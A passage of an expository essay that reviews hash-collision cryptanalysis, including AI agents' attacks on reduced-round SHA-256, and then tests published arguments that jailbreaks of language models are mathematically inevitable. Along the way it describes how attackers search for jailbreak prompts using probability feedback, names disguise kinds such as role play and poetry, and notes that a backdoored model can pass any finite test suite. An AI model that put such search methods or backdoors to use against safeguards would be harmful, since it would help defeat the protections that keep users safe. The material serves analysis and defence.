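A random pair meets each such condition about half the time, so meeting 100 conditions by chance would take about 2^100 attempts. However, the attacker chooses all 16 words of the block and can choose them so that the conditions in the early steps always hold, which leaves only the later steps to chance. If a pair meets the later conditions with probability p, the search takes about 1/p attempts, and it is faster than the birthday search if 1/p is less than 2^(n/2).

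### MD5 and SHA-1

Xiaoyun Wang, Dengguo Feng, Xuejia Lai and Hongbo Yu published collisions for MD5 in 2004. They needed about an hour on a large IBM server, whereas a birthday search would have taken about 2^64 hash evaluations. Other cryptographers refined the method until an ordinary computer could find an MD5 collision in under a second. In 2008, researchers used an MD5 collision to forge a certificate that would have let them impersonate any secure website. The structure that made collisions easy to find has helped much less with finding an input that matches a given MD5 hash, which is still impractical.

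Cryptographers knew how to find a SHA-1 collision, and roughly how much computation it would take, twelve years before anyone found one. In 2005, Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Yu described an attack that would take about 2^69 operations, compared with 2^80 for a birthday search, but they didn't have the computing power to run it. Marc Stevens and colleagues at the Dutch research institute CWI and at Google found the first collision in 2017, a pair of different PDF files with the same hash. Their search took about 2^63 operations, roughly 130,000 times fewer than a birthday search.

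### SHA-256 in late 2026

Nobody has proved that SHA-256 collisions are hard to find. Alamgir, Nejati and Bright attribute trust in the function to more than twenty years of intense scrutiny, during which cryptographers have found collisions only in versions with some of the 64 steps removed. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search* that attacks reached 24 steps in 2008 and 31 in 2013, and that the record then stood for more than a decade. The record has risen by eight steps in 2026, partly because computers have become much better at searching for the plans these attacks follow.

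| Steps out of 64 | Lowest published cost | Has anyone found a collision? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | practical | yes, in 2024 |
| 36 | about 2^58 | yes, in 2026 |
| 38 | about 2^91 | no |
| 39 | about 2^99 | no |
| 64 | 2^128 (birthday search) | no |

The attack on 39 steps shows where such gains come from. In *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) broke 38 steps in theory, with a complexity of 2^104.3, but their method was ineffective at 39. Their plan for 39 steps left 168 conditions to chance, giving a complexity of 2^168, far worse than a birthday search.

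In *Free State Words, Claws and Lists*, Porechna, Benisek and colleagues (2026) used the same plan and reduced the complexity to about 2^98.7. The plan places no conditions on two of the 32-bit words in the early state. Li and colleagues had fixed these words in advance, but Porechna and colleagues left them free. This let them rewrite a condition at step 16 as a small birthday problem, a search for two 32-bit inputs that a small function maps to the same value. Meeting the condition by chance takes about 2^32 trials, but with a small table of stored walks, each solution takes only about 2^11 evaluations. Freeing two more words then let them test each solution against a list of 9.7 million candidate blocks to meet the next condition. A pair must still get through steps 18 to 38 by chance, which happens with a probability of about 2^-74.5.

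Nobody has run this attack in full, which would take about 16,000 years at 10^18 operations a second. The estimated number of operations comes from tests of the attack's separate parts. In one test, the researchers expected about 78 candidates to meet the condition at step 17, and 83 did. Researchers have found 39-step collisions when they could also choose the state in which the function starts, but the SHA-256 standard fixes that state.

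### Collision searches by AI

AI agents wrote the programs behind the 39-step attack. Porechna and colleagues developed it on HashSmash, a public leaderboard for attacks on weakened hash functions set up by the companies Eigen Labs and Shielded Labs. Participants submitted attacks written by their coding agents, which used models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini. An automated judge reran the experiments and scored each attack by the computation it required. The first valid attack of this type, on 17 October 2026, scored 2^125.25, slightly worse than the leaderboard's ordinary birthday search at 2^124.3. A month later the score had fallen to 2^94.0, lower by a factor of more than two billion. Some of the improvement came from measuring the same search more accurately, and the records don't show which ideas came from the participants and which from their agents.

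AI models have found complete collisions in less-studied functions. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) contains 191 code-breaking tasks, mostly drawn from designs submitted to NIST's competitions for new standards. Faisal (2026) reports in *MiniMax Says Its Secret AI Model Cracked Cryptographic Puzzles* that an unreleased model from the Chinese company MiniMax produced the first practical collision attack on one of these designs, Waterfall-256. The attack takes 0.045 seconds on one processor core. The model also broke the collision resistance of another design, Blender-256. Both functions produce 256-bit hashes, so a birthday search on either would need about 2^128 evaluations, as it would for SHA-256. But NIST dropped both from its competition after the first round, and cryptographers have studied them far less than SHA-256.

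The cryptographer JP Aumasson doubts that language models will get much further against the established designs. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (Aumasson, 2026), he discusses an attack that Anthropic's Claude Mythos found on seven of the ten rounds of AES, the most widely used cipher. He considers it perhaps more significant that the model found nothing stronger. Later work on SHA-256 fits this view so far, because the best attack still falls 25 steps short of the full 64. But SHA-1 also looked safe until someone found the right structure, and models are improving quickly.

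In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies are withholding their methods, but they describe the weaknesses as mathematical flaws that "have always existed" and as unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026) adds that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, understands that the advance affects at least one widely used public-key system. Public-key systems are different from hash functions, so this doesn't suggest that anyone has found a shortcut for SHA-256.

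### Near misses

A searcher who sees only the hashes can't tell a near miss from a pair that was never close. Porechna and colleagues published a pair of messages that first depart from the plan at step 18. After 39 steps, the two outputs differ in 129 of their 256 bits, close to the average of 128 for unrelated outputs.

The search for the record Ramsey graph on 134 points was much easier in this respect, because the program could count the forbidden sets after each change and keep most of the changes that reduced the count. A program that did the same with SHA-256, keeping the pairs of inputs whose hashes agree in the most bits, would gain nothing, because the next change to either input would scramble its hash completely. Attackers get around this in the early steps of the hash function by computing the state after each step and comparing it with the plan. They can still compute the state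 in the later steps, but they can no longer control it.

Designers of hash functions try to deny searchers useful feedback, but developers of language models don't. They train a model by repeatedly adjusting its weights to improve its output slightly, which works only if small changes have small, measurable effects. Small changes to a prompt often have measurable effects too. For example, a searcher who can see the model's probabilities might find that a new wording raises the chance of a forbidden answer from one in a million to one in a thousand. The model would almost certainly refuse both versions, but the searcher would know which one to build on. The long failure to find a SHA-256 collision is therefore poor evidence that failing inputs in a language model, if there are any, would be as hard to find.

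## Applying Ramsey's theorem and the pigeonhole principle to a language model

SHA-256 must have collisions because it has more possible inputs than outputs. A similar guarantee for language models would prove that failing prompts exist before anyone had found one. Ramsey's theorem and the pigeonhole principle do apply to language models, but the patterns they guarantee are mostly harmless. Several authors have still published arguments that failures are inevitable, but each argument contains a step that doesn't hold.

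### Colouring pairs of prompts

If we fix the model's random choices, each of the 10^5000 prompts of 1,000 tokens gets one fixed reply. We can colour a pair of prompts red if they get the same reply and blue if they get different replies. Red pairs correspond to lines in a graph and blue pairs to missing lines, so Ramsey's theorem applies. Among any 4^k prompts, there must be k whose pairs all have the same colour. Since 4^8,304 is less than 10^5000, there must be 8,304 prompts that all get the same reply, or 8,304 prompts no two of which get the same reply.

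In this case, simply grouping prompts by their reply guarantees far more. If there are at least 10^2500 groups, taking one prompt from each gives a set of at least 10^2500 prompts with different replies. If there are fewer, some group contains more than 10^2500 prompts with the same reply.

Neither outcome is a failure. A model that refuses every message makes every pair red, so it satisfies the theorem without giving a harmful answer. A perfect model, which answers every harmless question well and refuses every harmful request, would satisfy the theorem too. Its 8,304 prompts might be differently worded requests for a bomb that all got the same refusal. Ramsey's theorem is true of every possible model, including the perfect one, so it can't show that a particular model has a failing input.

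The argument works only if every unavoidable pattern is a bad one. Suppose a streaming service promises playlists of rock and jazz in which no three evenly spaced songs belong to the same genre. Eight songs can meet this rule: jazz, rock, rock, jazz, jazz, rock, rock, jazz. Adding a ninth song breaks it, because jazz would match songs 1 and 5, while rock would match songs 3 and 6. In fact, all 512 possible arrangements of rock and jazz across nine songs contain a forbidden trio. Any program that has to produce a nine-song playlist under this rule will therefore fail, however well its developers trained it, but failure is no longer guaranteed if the program may decline the request.

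Tamburini (2025) applies Ramsey's theorem to machine learning more directly, in a paper mainly about a new way to estimate Ramsey numbers. He colours a pair of inputs red if a model gives them nearly equal scores, and he describes a large all-red set as a group of "mutually confusable points". He argues that with enough inputs, adversarially vulnerable patterns become "Ramsey-inevitable".

Ramsey's theorem guarantees a large set of inputs whose pairs are all one colour, but that colour could be blue. The pigeonhole principle guarantees a red set if the scores run from 0 to 1 and "nearly equal" means within 0.01. When 10,000 inputs are sorted by score into 100 bins, each 0.01 wide, at least one bin holds 100 or more inputs, and all their pairs are red. But a classifier that correctly gives 100 photographs of cats a score above 0.99 also produces such a set. Confusing the inputs is harmful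 only if they need different treatment, which neither theorem guarantees.

Tamburini offers a partial answer for classifiers, a stricter definition under which a pair is red only if the scores stay close in every direction an attacker might push them. Red sets might then matter more, but the bins no longer guarantee one, and Ramsey's theorem may give a blue set instead. He also proposes a numerical test for when all-red sets become unavoidable and tries it on R(5,5), which is known to lie between 43 and 46. The test quantity is between 10^-13 and 10^-11 for 43, 44 and 46 points, but about 10^-289 for 45. However, the run for 45 used four times as many random vectors and twice the damping. By his formula for the collapsed case, those settings alone shrink the quantity by more than 250 orders of magnitude.

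### How many prompts a richer pattern needs

The playlist is the smallest case of van der Waerden's theorem. For every k there is a length W(k) such that any two-colour list of that length contains k evenly spaced entries of the same colour, and W(3) = 9. To apply the theorem to a model, we could list all the prompts in alphabetical order and mark each one as answered or refused. If there are at least W(k) prompts, the list must contain k evenly spaced prompts that are either all answered or all refused.

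It is hard to say how large W(k) is. Timothy Gowers proved in 2001 that

W(k) < 2^(2^(2^(2^(2^(k+9))))).

For k = 3, where the true answer is 9, the innermost power in the formula is 2^12, or 4,096. The next is 2^4,096, which has 1,234 digits. The one after that has more than 10^1232 digits, while 10^5000 has only 5,001, and the formula still requires taking two more powers.

Ronald Graham conjectured that W(k) is less than 2^(k²). If he was right, 10^5000 prompts are enough to guarantee 128 evenly spaced prompts with the same treatment. With that many prompts, Gowers's proven bound doesn't guarantee even three. So a set of prompts too large for any tester to get through may still be far smaller than a theorem's proven threshold. Whether the pattern would do any harm is a separate question.

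### Spurious correlations in large datasets

Ramsey-style theorems support a warning about large datasets. In 2008, Chris Anderson of *Wired* magazine argued that with enough data, correlations could replace scientific theories. Calude and Longo (2016), in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, used the theorems of Ramsey and van der Waerden to argue against him.

Suppose a table records, for each month, whether marriages and drownings rose together. For any number k, a long enough table must contain k evenly spaced months with the same entry, which a researcher might take for a cycle. This would be true even if someone had filled in the table by flipping coins. Calude and Longo call a correlation spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database.

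They then argue that most correlations in very large databases are spurious, because most possible databases are random, in the sense that no program much shorter than the data can reproduce them. There are too few short programs to produce more than a tiny share of long strings. For example, fewer than one in 10^82 strings of 2,048 bits can be compressed by 13.6%. Yet any long enough string, even an incompressible one, must contain the patterns that van der Waerden's theorem guarantees.

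The patterns can also be common. *Using Ramsey theory to measure unavoidable spurious correlations in Big Data* (2017) applies A. W. Goodman's 1959 theorem, which gives the minimum number of single-coloured trios, meaning sets of three points that are all related or all unrelated to each other. Among 1,000 data points, at least 41,417,000 of the 166,167,000 trios, about a quarter, must be single-coloured, so a few random draws would find one.

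A pattern in a large dataset is therefore weak evidence of a law if the researcher would have accepted any pattern of that kind. This doesn't mean that most correlations in real datasets are spurious, because the count covers all possible databases, whereas real ones record things that have causes, such as weather, illness or shopping. Calude and Longo mention Chinese doctors in the tenth century who noticed that a mild smallpox infection could prevent a severe one, a correlation that held up. They say they object to the idea that data mining can replace science, not to data mining itself. Calude and Svozil (2019) later studied laws that emerge from numbers in *Spurious, Emergent Laws in Number Worlds* and found a mixture of meaningful and spurious ones.

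A language model may well learn some spurious patterns from its training data, and these may cause errors. But the theorems don't show which patterns a model will learn, or whether any will lead to an output its developers forbid.

### Two prompts with the same final state

The pigeonhole principle gives a sharper result, because computers store numbers with limited precision. A transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, computes a list of numbers, called a state, at each position in the prompt. The state at the last position determines the probabilities for the next token. Suppose this state has 12,288 numbers, as in OpenAI's GPT-3, and the computer stores each in 16 bits. The state then takes up 196,608 bits, so it can have at most 2^196,608 values.

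If the vocabulary has 2^17 tokens, each token carries 17 bits, so there are 2^204,000 prompts of 12,000 tokens. That is more than the number of possible states, so at least two of these prompts must end in exactly the same state and get the same next-token prediction. On average, each state is shared by at least 2^7,392 prompts, a number with more than 2,000 digits. Collisions are guaranteed among prompts of any given length from 11,566 tokens up. The 10^5000 prompts of 1,000 tokens number only about 2^16,610, which is fewer than the possible states, so the principle doesn't guarantee any collisions among them.

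A collision is a failure only if the two prompts need different predictions. If one ends with a question whose answer is "Yes" and the other with a question whose answer is "No", the model must get at least one wrong or split its probability between the two answers. But most of these prompts are gibberish, and many of the sensible ones need the same next word, so a perfect model could send all of those to a single state.

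Two prompts with the same final state may also lead to different replies after a shared first token, because a transformer computes the state for each new token using what it stored for every earlier position. For 12,000 positions, the states in one layer hold about 2.4 billion bits, far more than the 204,000 bits in the prompt, so the pigeonhole principle doesn't guarantee that two prompts share all of those states.

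The argument does prove a failure for some networks. A simple recurrent network reads a prompt one token at a time and keeps only a single state, which it updates after each token. Suppose that state holds 196,608 bits and the task is to repeat any 12,000-token document word for word. At least two different documents must leave the network in the same state. Every such collision causes a failure, because the network then gives the same output for both documents and so copies at least one of them wrongly.

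The recurrent network can copy at most one in 2^7,392 documents correctly, so a single document of random tokens would almost certainly make it fail. But ordinary English compresses to perhaps one or two bits per character, so 12,000 tokens of it need fewer than 100,000 bits, which would fit in the network's state.

### Are language models injective?

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that transformers are almost always injective, meaning that different prompts lead to different final states. This doesn't contradict the pigeonhole result, because their theorem assumes exact arithmetic, in which a single number can take infinitely many values.

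The proof holds two prompts fixed and treats the weights as the variable. The squared distance between the prompts' final states is a real-analytic function of the weights, a type of smooth function that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. Randomly chosen weights have no chance of landing in a set of measure zero. Nikolaou and colleagues describe weights for which the two states differ, which rules out the first possibility. They then show that gradient descent, the usual training method, can't move randomly chosen weights into this measure-zero set. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the result extends to all pairs of them at once.

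The exceptions they name include giving two tokens identical numerical codes, which would make every pair of prompts that differ only by swapping those tokens collide. Rounding can also create collisions, and the 16-bit example depends on this. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) makes the related point that a transformer's components are not injective on arbitrary inputs, but language models count as invertible if the inputs are restricted.

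Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of collision tests on six language models and found no collisions. Even the closest pairs of states were much farther apart than their threshold of 10^-6. This is good evidence that the models don't routinely give different prompts the same state, but weak evidence that no collisions exist. GPT-2 Small, one of the models they tested, has a state of 768 numbers. If its states behaved like random strings of 768 × 16 bits, a birthday search would need about 2^6,144 prompts to find one collision.

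Their method for recovering a prompt from its states tries each token in the vocabulary until one reproduces the state at the first position, then does the same for the second position, and so on. A 12,000-token prompt takes at most about 1.6 billion trials, although there are 2^204,000 possible prompts of that length. The method needs the states at every position. In exact arithmetic, the final state alone also identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave to future work an efficient way to recover the prompt from it.

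None of this affects how safe a model is. A model can produce the same reply from two different states, and an injective model can still answer every harmful request.

### Vassilev's unprovable statement

Vassilev's argument from Gödel's theorem is of a different kind, called a diagonal argument. A diagonal argument uses a checker's description to build a case that the checker gets wrong. Suppose a company has a checker that reads any program and always declares it safe or unsafe. Someone can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, then deletes the user's files if the verdict is "safe" and stops if it is "unsafe", so either verdict is wrong.

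Unlike a Ramsey argument, this one provides a counterexample without a search, because anyone who has the checker can write the program. But the guaranteed error may be harmless. A cautious checker will call the program unsafe, and its only mistake will be to block a program that would have done nothing.

Vassilev uses a version of Gödel's theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. The proof runs as follows:

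1. Choose a large number n. For each prompt x that the policy blocks, consider the statement "no program of n bits or fewer prints x".
2. There are finitely many such programs, and each prints at most one prompt. There are infinitely many blocked prompts, since anyone can lengthen one with padding. The statement is therefore true for some of them.
3. Write a program that goes through every blocked prompt and every possible proof, and prints the first prompt for which the checker verifies the statement. The program has to contain the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits, and some fixed code. For large n, it is much shorter than n bits.
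4. If this program ever printed a prompt, the statement about that prompt would be false, and the checker would have verified a falsehood. A reliable checker therefore never verifies the statement for any prompt.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. But the prompt x in his proof comes from a set he defines as the prompts that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so the guardrails have already stopped it.

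The proof doesn't give a prompt for which the statement is true but unprovable, because its search program never prints anything. We can still make one that almost certainly qualifies by writing a request for bomb-making instructions and adding the results of n + 100 coin flips. Programs of n bits or fewer can print at most one in 2^99 of the possible results. If n is large enough, no checker can prove the statement about this prompt, but a simple filter for requests about bombs could block it.

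A second version of the theorem covers real systems, which accept only prompts of limited length. In one of the proof's two cases, each blocked prompt can be printed by a short program, so the statement is false for every blocked prompt. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker doesn't verify the statement, but a checker shouldn't verify a false statement.

His better argument, which doesn't use Gödel, is that guardrails have to interpret ordinary language and attackers can exploit its ambiguity. His examples include poetry, role play, pictures made of keyboard characters and extreme politeness. Each time developers block one kind of disguise, attackers may find another. This argument rests on experience, and whether or not the theorem is true, it supports his practical advice that defenders should keep searching for new adversarial prompts and updating their policies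 to cover them.

### Yao's impossibility proofs

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, presents five "pillars of impossibility" for AI safety. One is the claim that safe networks have measure zero among all settings of the weights, so training would almost never find one. To prove it, Yao starts with a safe network, changes the weights slightly to reduce its safety margin, and concludes that it is no longer safe. But if the margin is 5 and only 1 is required, a small enough change leaves the network safe.

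A network with only two weights, w and b, is enough to refute the claim. Suppose it computes w × x + b for an input x between 0 and 1, and any output above zero counts as harmful. If w is between −1 and 1 and b is between −6 and −4, the output is never higher than −3. These safe settings fill a square of area 4, so they don't have measure zero. Yao's own experiment is also evidence against the claim. He sampled 50,000 simple policies at random, and 186 of them (0.372%) fell below his hazard threshold. Safe policies are rare by that standard, but if they had measure zero, random sampling would almost certainly have found none.

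Another proof counts functions. If an input has m bits, there are 2^m inputs and 2^(2^m) ways to assign each of them an output of 0 or 1. Yao assumes that only one of these functions is safe, the one that outputs 0 for every input. For four bits, that is one function in 65,536. Safe functions are this rare because the assumption treats every answer as harmful, so only a model that always refuses is safe. If three of the 16 inputs called for a refusal and the model could do anything with the other 13, one function in eight would be safe. Even then, the count would only give the probability that a function drawn at random is safe, and developers don't choose models at random.

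Yao also gives a diagonal argument that no list of alignment techniques can make every model safe. He defines a model that, on inputs labelled k, does the opposite of what a simple safe model would do after treatment with the k-th technique. Unlike Vassilev's proof, this one fully specifies its counterexample. But the proof requires the model to keep misbehaving after treatment, and nothing in the construction ensures that it will. For example, one possible technique is to replace the model with one that always refuses, which works on any model, including Yao's.

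His claim about testing is correct. For any finite set of tests, some model passes them all but fails on an input outside the set. The proof builds such a model by adding a backdoor, but this doesn't show that a particular model has one. The paper's results on verifying safety also concern how hard it is to check a model, not whether a failing input exists. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, cites these results to support his own scepticism but adds that such worst-case results don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

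Yao anticipates the objection that worst cases may never come up in practice. He replies that a highly capable system with the wrong goals would look for them, and that a single failure might be catastrophic. This is a good reason to worry about very rare failing inputs, but not to think that every useful model has some.

In a second paper, *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (Yao, 2025), he argues that every network powerful enough to be useful must be full of catastrophic failures. He relies on a theorem by the mathematician Hassler Whitney, which he says shows that almost every smooth function is dense with singularities, where its derivatives change rapidly and its behaviour becomes catastrophic. But Whitney proved that the singularities of a typical smooth map from one plane to another lie along curves, with special ones at isolated points, so they are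 not dense. A singularity also doesn't have to involve rapid change. The function x² has one at zero, where its slope changes at the same rate as everywhere else and its output barely changes.

Next, Yao argues that large networks must be able to approximate catastrophic functions because they can approximate any continuous function. But the same family of networks can also approximate harmless functions, and a trained model is just one member of that family. Showing that a particular transformer can produce a forbidden output requires a theorem about that transformer.

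Yao gives numbers for networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. The slope of a ReLU unit jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, forming a kink, and Yao counts points near these kinks as catastrophic. The output doesn't jump there, since moving the input from 0 to 0.001 moves the output from 0 to 0.001. By this count, a network can be safe only if its complexity, measured in neurons or weights, is below about 0.00003. A network with one weight, set to zero so that it always outputs zero, would far exceed this limit.

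Even a real jump in output is not necessarily a failure. For example, a good translation should change abruptly when a user adds the word "not" to the sentence being translated.

Larger networks don't always have denser failures. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) studies networks with random weights. When the number of layers is fixed, these networks have inputs for which a small change flips the sign of the output. But if the number of layers is at least the cube of the number of input variables, and the layers are wide enough, the output very probably has the same sign for every input. This result doesn't show that trained networks are stable, because their weights are not random.

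Yao argues that networks work so well because ordinary inputs occupy a small part of the input space. He says a random test is unlikely to hit a failure, while an attacker can find one easily. This may be true of some systems, and adversarial examples, which are inputs an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake, are evidence for it. But people found those examples by searching particular networks, which doesn't support the claim in the way a theorem about all networks would.

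## A proof that transformers can produce any output

Ramsey's theorem and the pigeonhole principle hold for perfect models too, so a guarantee of failing prompts would have to come from a theorem about the networks themselves. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove that for any output, including a harmful one, some input makes a transformer produce it. However, the inputs in their proof are lists of numbers that need not correspond to any text, so a chatbot could satisfy the theorem and still have no failing prompt.

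### Which networks are surjective

A function is surjective if every possible output comes from some input. For real numbers, x³ is surjective, because every number has a cube root, but x² is not, because no number squares to −1.

Whether a network is surjective depends on its weights. The function w × x, with a single weight w, is surjective unless w is zero. Jiang and Haghtalab call a type of network almost always surjective if the exceptions, like w = 0 here, have measure zero among all settings of the weights. They also ignore any measure-zero set of outputs that the network can't produce. They argue that training is random enough that it is very unlikely to end on an exception.

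A transformer alternates between attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, and small two-layer networks, which process each position separately. Standard attention uses softmax, a formula that turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to one. Linear attention omits softmax to save computation. Most large transformers also use pre-layer normalization, which rescales each layer's input to a standard size before the layer processes it and then adds the original input to the layer's output.

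| Component | Almost always surjective? |
|---|---|
| Two-layer network with ReLU units | no |
| Softmax attention | no |
| Linear attention | yes |
| Two-layer network or softmax attention, with pre-layer normalization | yes |

A "no" means only that the exceptions take up some volume, possibly tiny, among the settings of the weights. A ReLU unit never outputs a negative number, so if all the weights from these units to the network's first output are positive, that output can't fall below a fixed value. With 1,000 units and random signs, this happens with probability 2^-1,000, which is still enough for a "no". For softmax attention, Jiang and Haghtalab find weights for which a small output at the first position rules out a very large one at the second. Linear attention behaves more like x³. If each position holds a single number, the first output is a constant times the cube of the first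 input, and one can then solve for the later inputs one at a time.

### The proof

Let x be the list of numbers that enters a layer, and treat it as a point in space. Layer normalization, written LN, subtracts the average from each number, rescales the list to a fixed length, and then applies a learned scaling and shift. LN(x) therefore stays within a fixed distance of zero, however large x is. If f is the layer's own computation, the whole layer is

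g(x) = f(LN(x)) + x.

Jiang and Haghtalab prove that g is surjective for every continuous f:

1. LN(x) always lies in a ball of fixed size, and a continuous function is bounded on such a ball. The length of f(LN(x)) is therefore never more than some number M.
2. Choose any target output y. An input x produces it if f(LN(x)) + x = y, which is the same as x = y − f(LN(x)).
3. Consider the function F(x) = y − f(LN(x)). Its output is never longer than the length of y plus M, so F maps a large enough ball into itself.
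4. By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, every continuous function from a ball to itself leaves at least one point where it was. This point satisfies x = F(x), so it is an input that produces y.

The same argument works for a sequence of positions at once. A composition of surjective functions is surjective, so the argument also holds for any number of layers. Some input therefore makes the last layer's final state favour a chosen token, as long as that token's vector points in a direction that separates it from the others.

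Safety training changes f, but the layer still has the form f(LN(x)) + x, so no amount of training can remove this property.

### Looking for the fixed point

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that the input exists without giving a practical way to find it. Suppose x is a single number, 3 sin x replaces f(LN(x)), and the target is 10, so we need to solve x + 3 sin x = 10. The function F(x) = 10 − 3 sin x always gives a number between 7 and 13, so it has a fixed point in that range.

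The obvious method, applying F repeatedly from some starting number, fails here. The equation has three solutions, and F moves numbers near each one farther from it, so the sequence never settles unless it lands exactly on a solution.

Searching by halving is easy when there is only one unknown number. The left side of the equation is about 9.0 at x = 7 and 14.3 at x = 13, so it must equal 10 somewhere in between. Checking the midpoint shows which half contains a solution, and twenty such checks locate the solution, x ≈ 11.89, to within 0.00001.

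This method doesn't extend to many dimensions, where there is no single interval to halve. A grid with ten values for each of the 768 numbers in a state of GPT-2 Small would have 10^768 points. A searcher with black-box access to a function of n numbers can do little better in the worst case. Attias, Dagan and colleagues (2025) report in *Smoothed Analysis of Nash Equilibrium and Fixed Point Computation* that the best known bound on the number of queries grows like (L/ε)^(n−1), where L limits how fast the function changes and ε is the permitted error, and that nearly this many are needed. With L/ε = 10 and n = 768, the bound is around 10^767 queries.

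According to *The Randomized Query Complexity of Finding a Tarski Fixed Point* (2024), work on these limits began in 1989 with hard functions built from a hidden walk. The fixed point lies at the end of a long, winding path, and queries away from the path reveal almost nothing about where it leads. Attias and colleagues show that the number of queries needed can still grow exponentially with n after the function is randomly perturbed.

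White-box access may not help much either. Finding an approximate Brouwer fixed point is complete for a class of search problems called PPAD, so an efficient method for it would solve every problem in the class. The defining problem, which *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) calls End-of-Line, uses two circuits to describe an enormous collection of lines. One circuit gives the next point on a line and the other gives the previous point. The searcher knows one end of a line and must find another end. Another end must exist because a line in a finite space can't go on forever, but following the line to reach it might take 2^200 steps.

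The fixed-point problem is already this hard in three dimensions if the permitted error is tiny, and in many dimensions even for a constant error, as *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains. Nobody has proved that PPAD problems have no efficient solution, but results from cryptography give evidence that they have none. Batziou, Hollender and colleagues (2026) list many of these results in *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail*. One from 2026 derives the hardness of PPAD from the assumed hardness of a lattice problem, which is to find a short combination of given vectors that satisfies a set of equations.

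The solution is much easier to find when the function is a contraction, which means it brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed proportion. If we replace 3 sin x with ½ sin x, then F(x) = 10 − ½ sin x is a contraction, and each application at least halves the distance to the solution. Twenty applications reduce the error by a factor of at least a million. Stefan Banach proved in 1922 that repeated application converges to the solution for every contraction, so his theorem, unlike Brouwer's, gives a method for finding it.

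The method is slow if the function barely contracts. When each step removes only a billionth of the error, a millionfold reduction takes about 14 billion steps. *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points* (Chen, Li and Yannakakis, 2026) gives an alternative. The number of queries it needs grows in proportion to the number of dimensions and the digits of accuracy, no matter how weak the contraction is. However, the computing time between queries can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

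Another approach is to change the problem gradually. In the equation x + t × 3 sin x = 10, the solution for t = 0 is 10. As t rises to 1, the solution moves smoothly from 10 to 11.89, and a program can follow it in small steps. Jiang and Haghtalab use the same idea in a second proof of their theorem, by gradually switching on f. But in many dimensions, the path of solutions may turn back on itself or be exponentially long.

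### Inputs for GPT-2

These limits all concern the worst case, and a trained network may be far from it. Jiang and Haghtalab tried to find inputs that would make GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, produce 45 chosen texts. Twenty were sentences of 7 to 37 words from New York Times articles published in 2025, which GPT-2 could not have seen in training. The other 25 were strings of up to 50 random words.

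GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the output at each position depends only on the input there and at earlier positions. The search could therefore find one input vector, fix it, and move on to the next. For each position, it started from a vector of zeros and took 200 steps of gradient descent, each adjusting the vector to bring the output closer to the target.

The existence proof is non-constructive, but gradient descent, a standard search method, found an input for each of the 45 texts on this network. The search took about ten seconds per token on one graphics processor, so a text of 50 tokens would take less than nine minutes. Gradient descent is not guaranteed to succeed here, but the gradient provided useful feedback at every step.

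The result is also relevant to copyright cases, where a court might take a model's reproduction of a newspaper article as evidence that the developer trained the model on it. Such evidence is weak if the person testing the model could choose any input vectors, because Jiang and Haghtalab's search made GPT-2 reproduce sentences from articles written years after its training.

### From vectors to prompts

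When a user types text into a chatbot, the system converts each token into a fixed vector. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, only 100,000 vectors can appear at each position. The vectors that produced the newspaper sentences need not be among them, or even close to any of them. Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge that their theorems assume control over the input vectors themselves and so don't directly apply to attacks that use prompts.

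Because of this gap, the theorem does not prove that jailbreaks exist. Suppose we change the last layer of any transformer with pre-layer normalization so that it always adds one enormous vector in the direction of the token "No". Provided that direction separates "No" from the other tokens, the added vector outweighs anything a text prompt can contribute, so the network outputs only "No". This is another always-refusing model, yet it is surjective because its last layer still has the form f(LN(x)) + x. Someone who could submit any vector could cancel the addition with an equally large vector in the opposite direction, but a text prompt can't do this because no token has such a vector.

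When prompts and replies have limited length, the pigeonhole principle can rule out surjectivity. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 prompts of 1,000 tokens but 10^10,000 possible replies of 2,000 tokens. If the model's random choices are fixed, each prompt produces only one reply, so at most one in 10^5000 of these replies can ever appear. Most of the others are gibberish, so this doesn't show that any harmful reply is unreachable.

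The theorem also assumes that the searcher supplies an input vector for every position in the output. A chatbot instead generates its reply one token at a time and feeds each token back in as input. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that a simplified version of this process is never surjective. Layer normalization limits how far a transformer can move any vector, however many positions came before. If the first output vector becomes the next input, the second output must lie within a fixed distance of the first, which rules out most pairs. But a real chatbot feeds back the vector of the token it chose instead of its raw output vector, so this result doesn't prove that any particular text is impossible either.

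A company can also put a filter between the model and the user. The theorem covers only the network, and the combined product cannot output any text the filter blocks, whatever vectors go in. Jiang and Haghtalab take their result as further evidence that safety training is not enough on its own and that filters have a role. The construction with the added vector weakens this inference, since it blocks every harmful reply to a text prompt by changing only the weights. But it also makes the model useless, and the theorem doesn't show whether a useful model could do the same.

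Even where the theorem applies, it may not imply much danger. If f always outputs zero, the layer copies its input, so it is surjective, but only someone who already had bomb instructions could get it to output them. Jiang and Haghtalab similarly point out that an attacker has to know a harmful text to find the input that makes a language model produce it.

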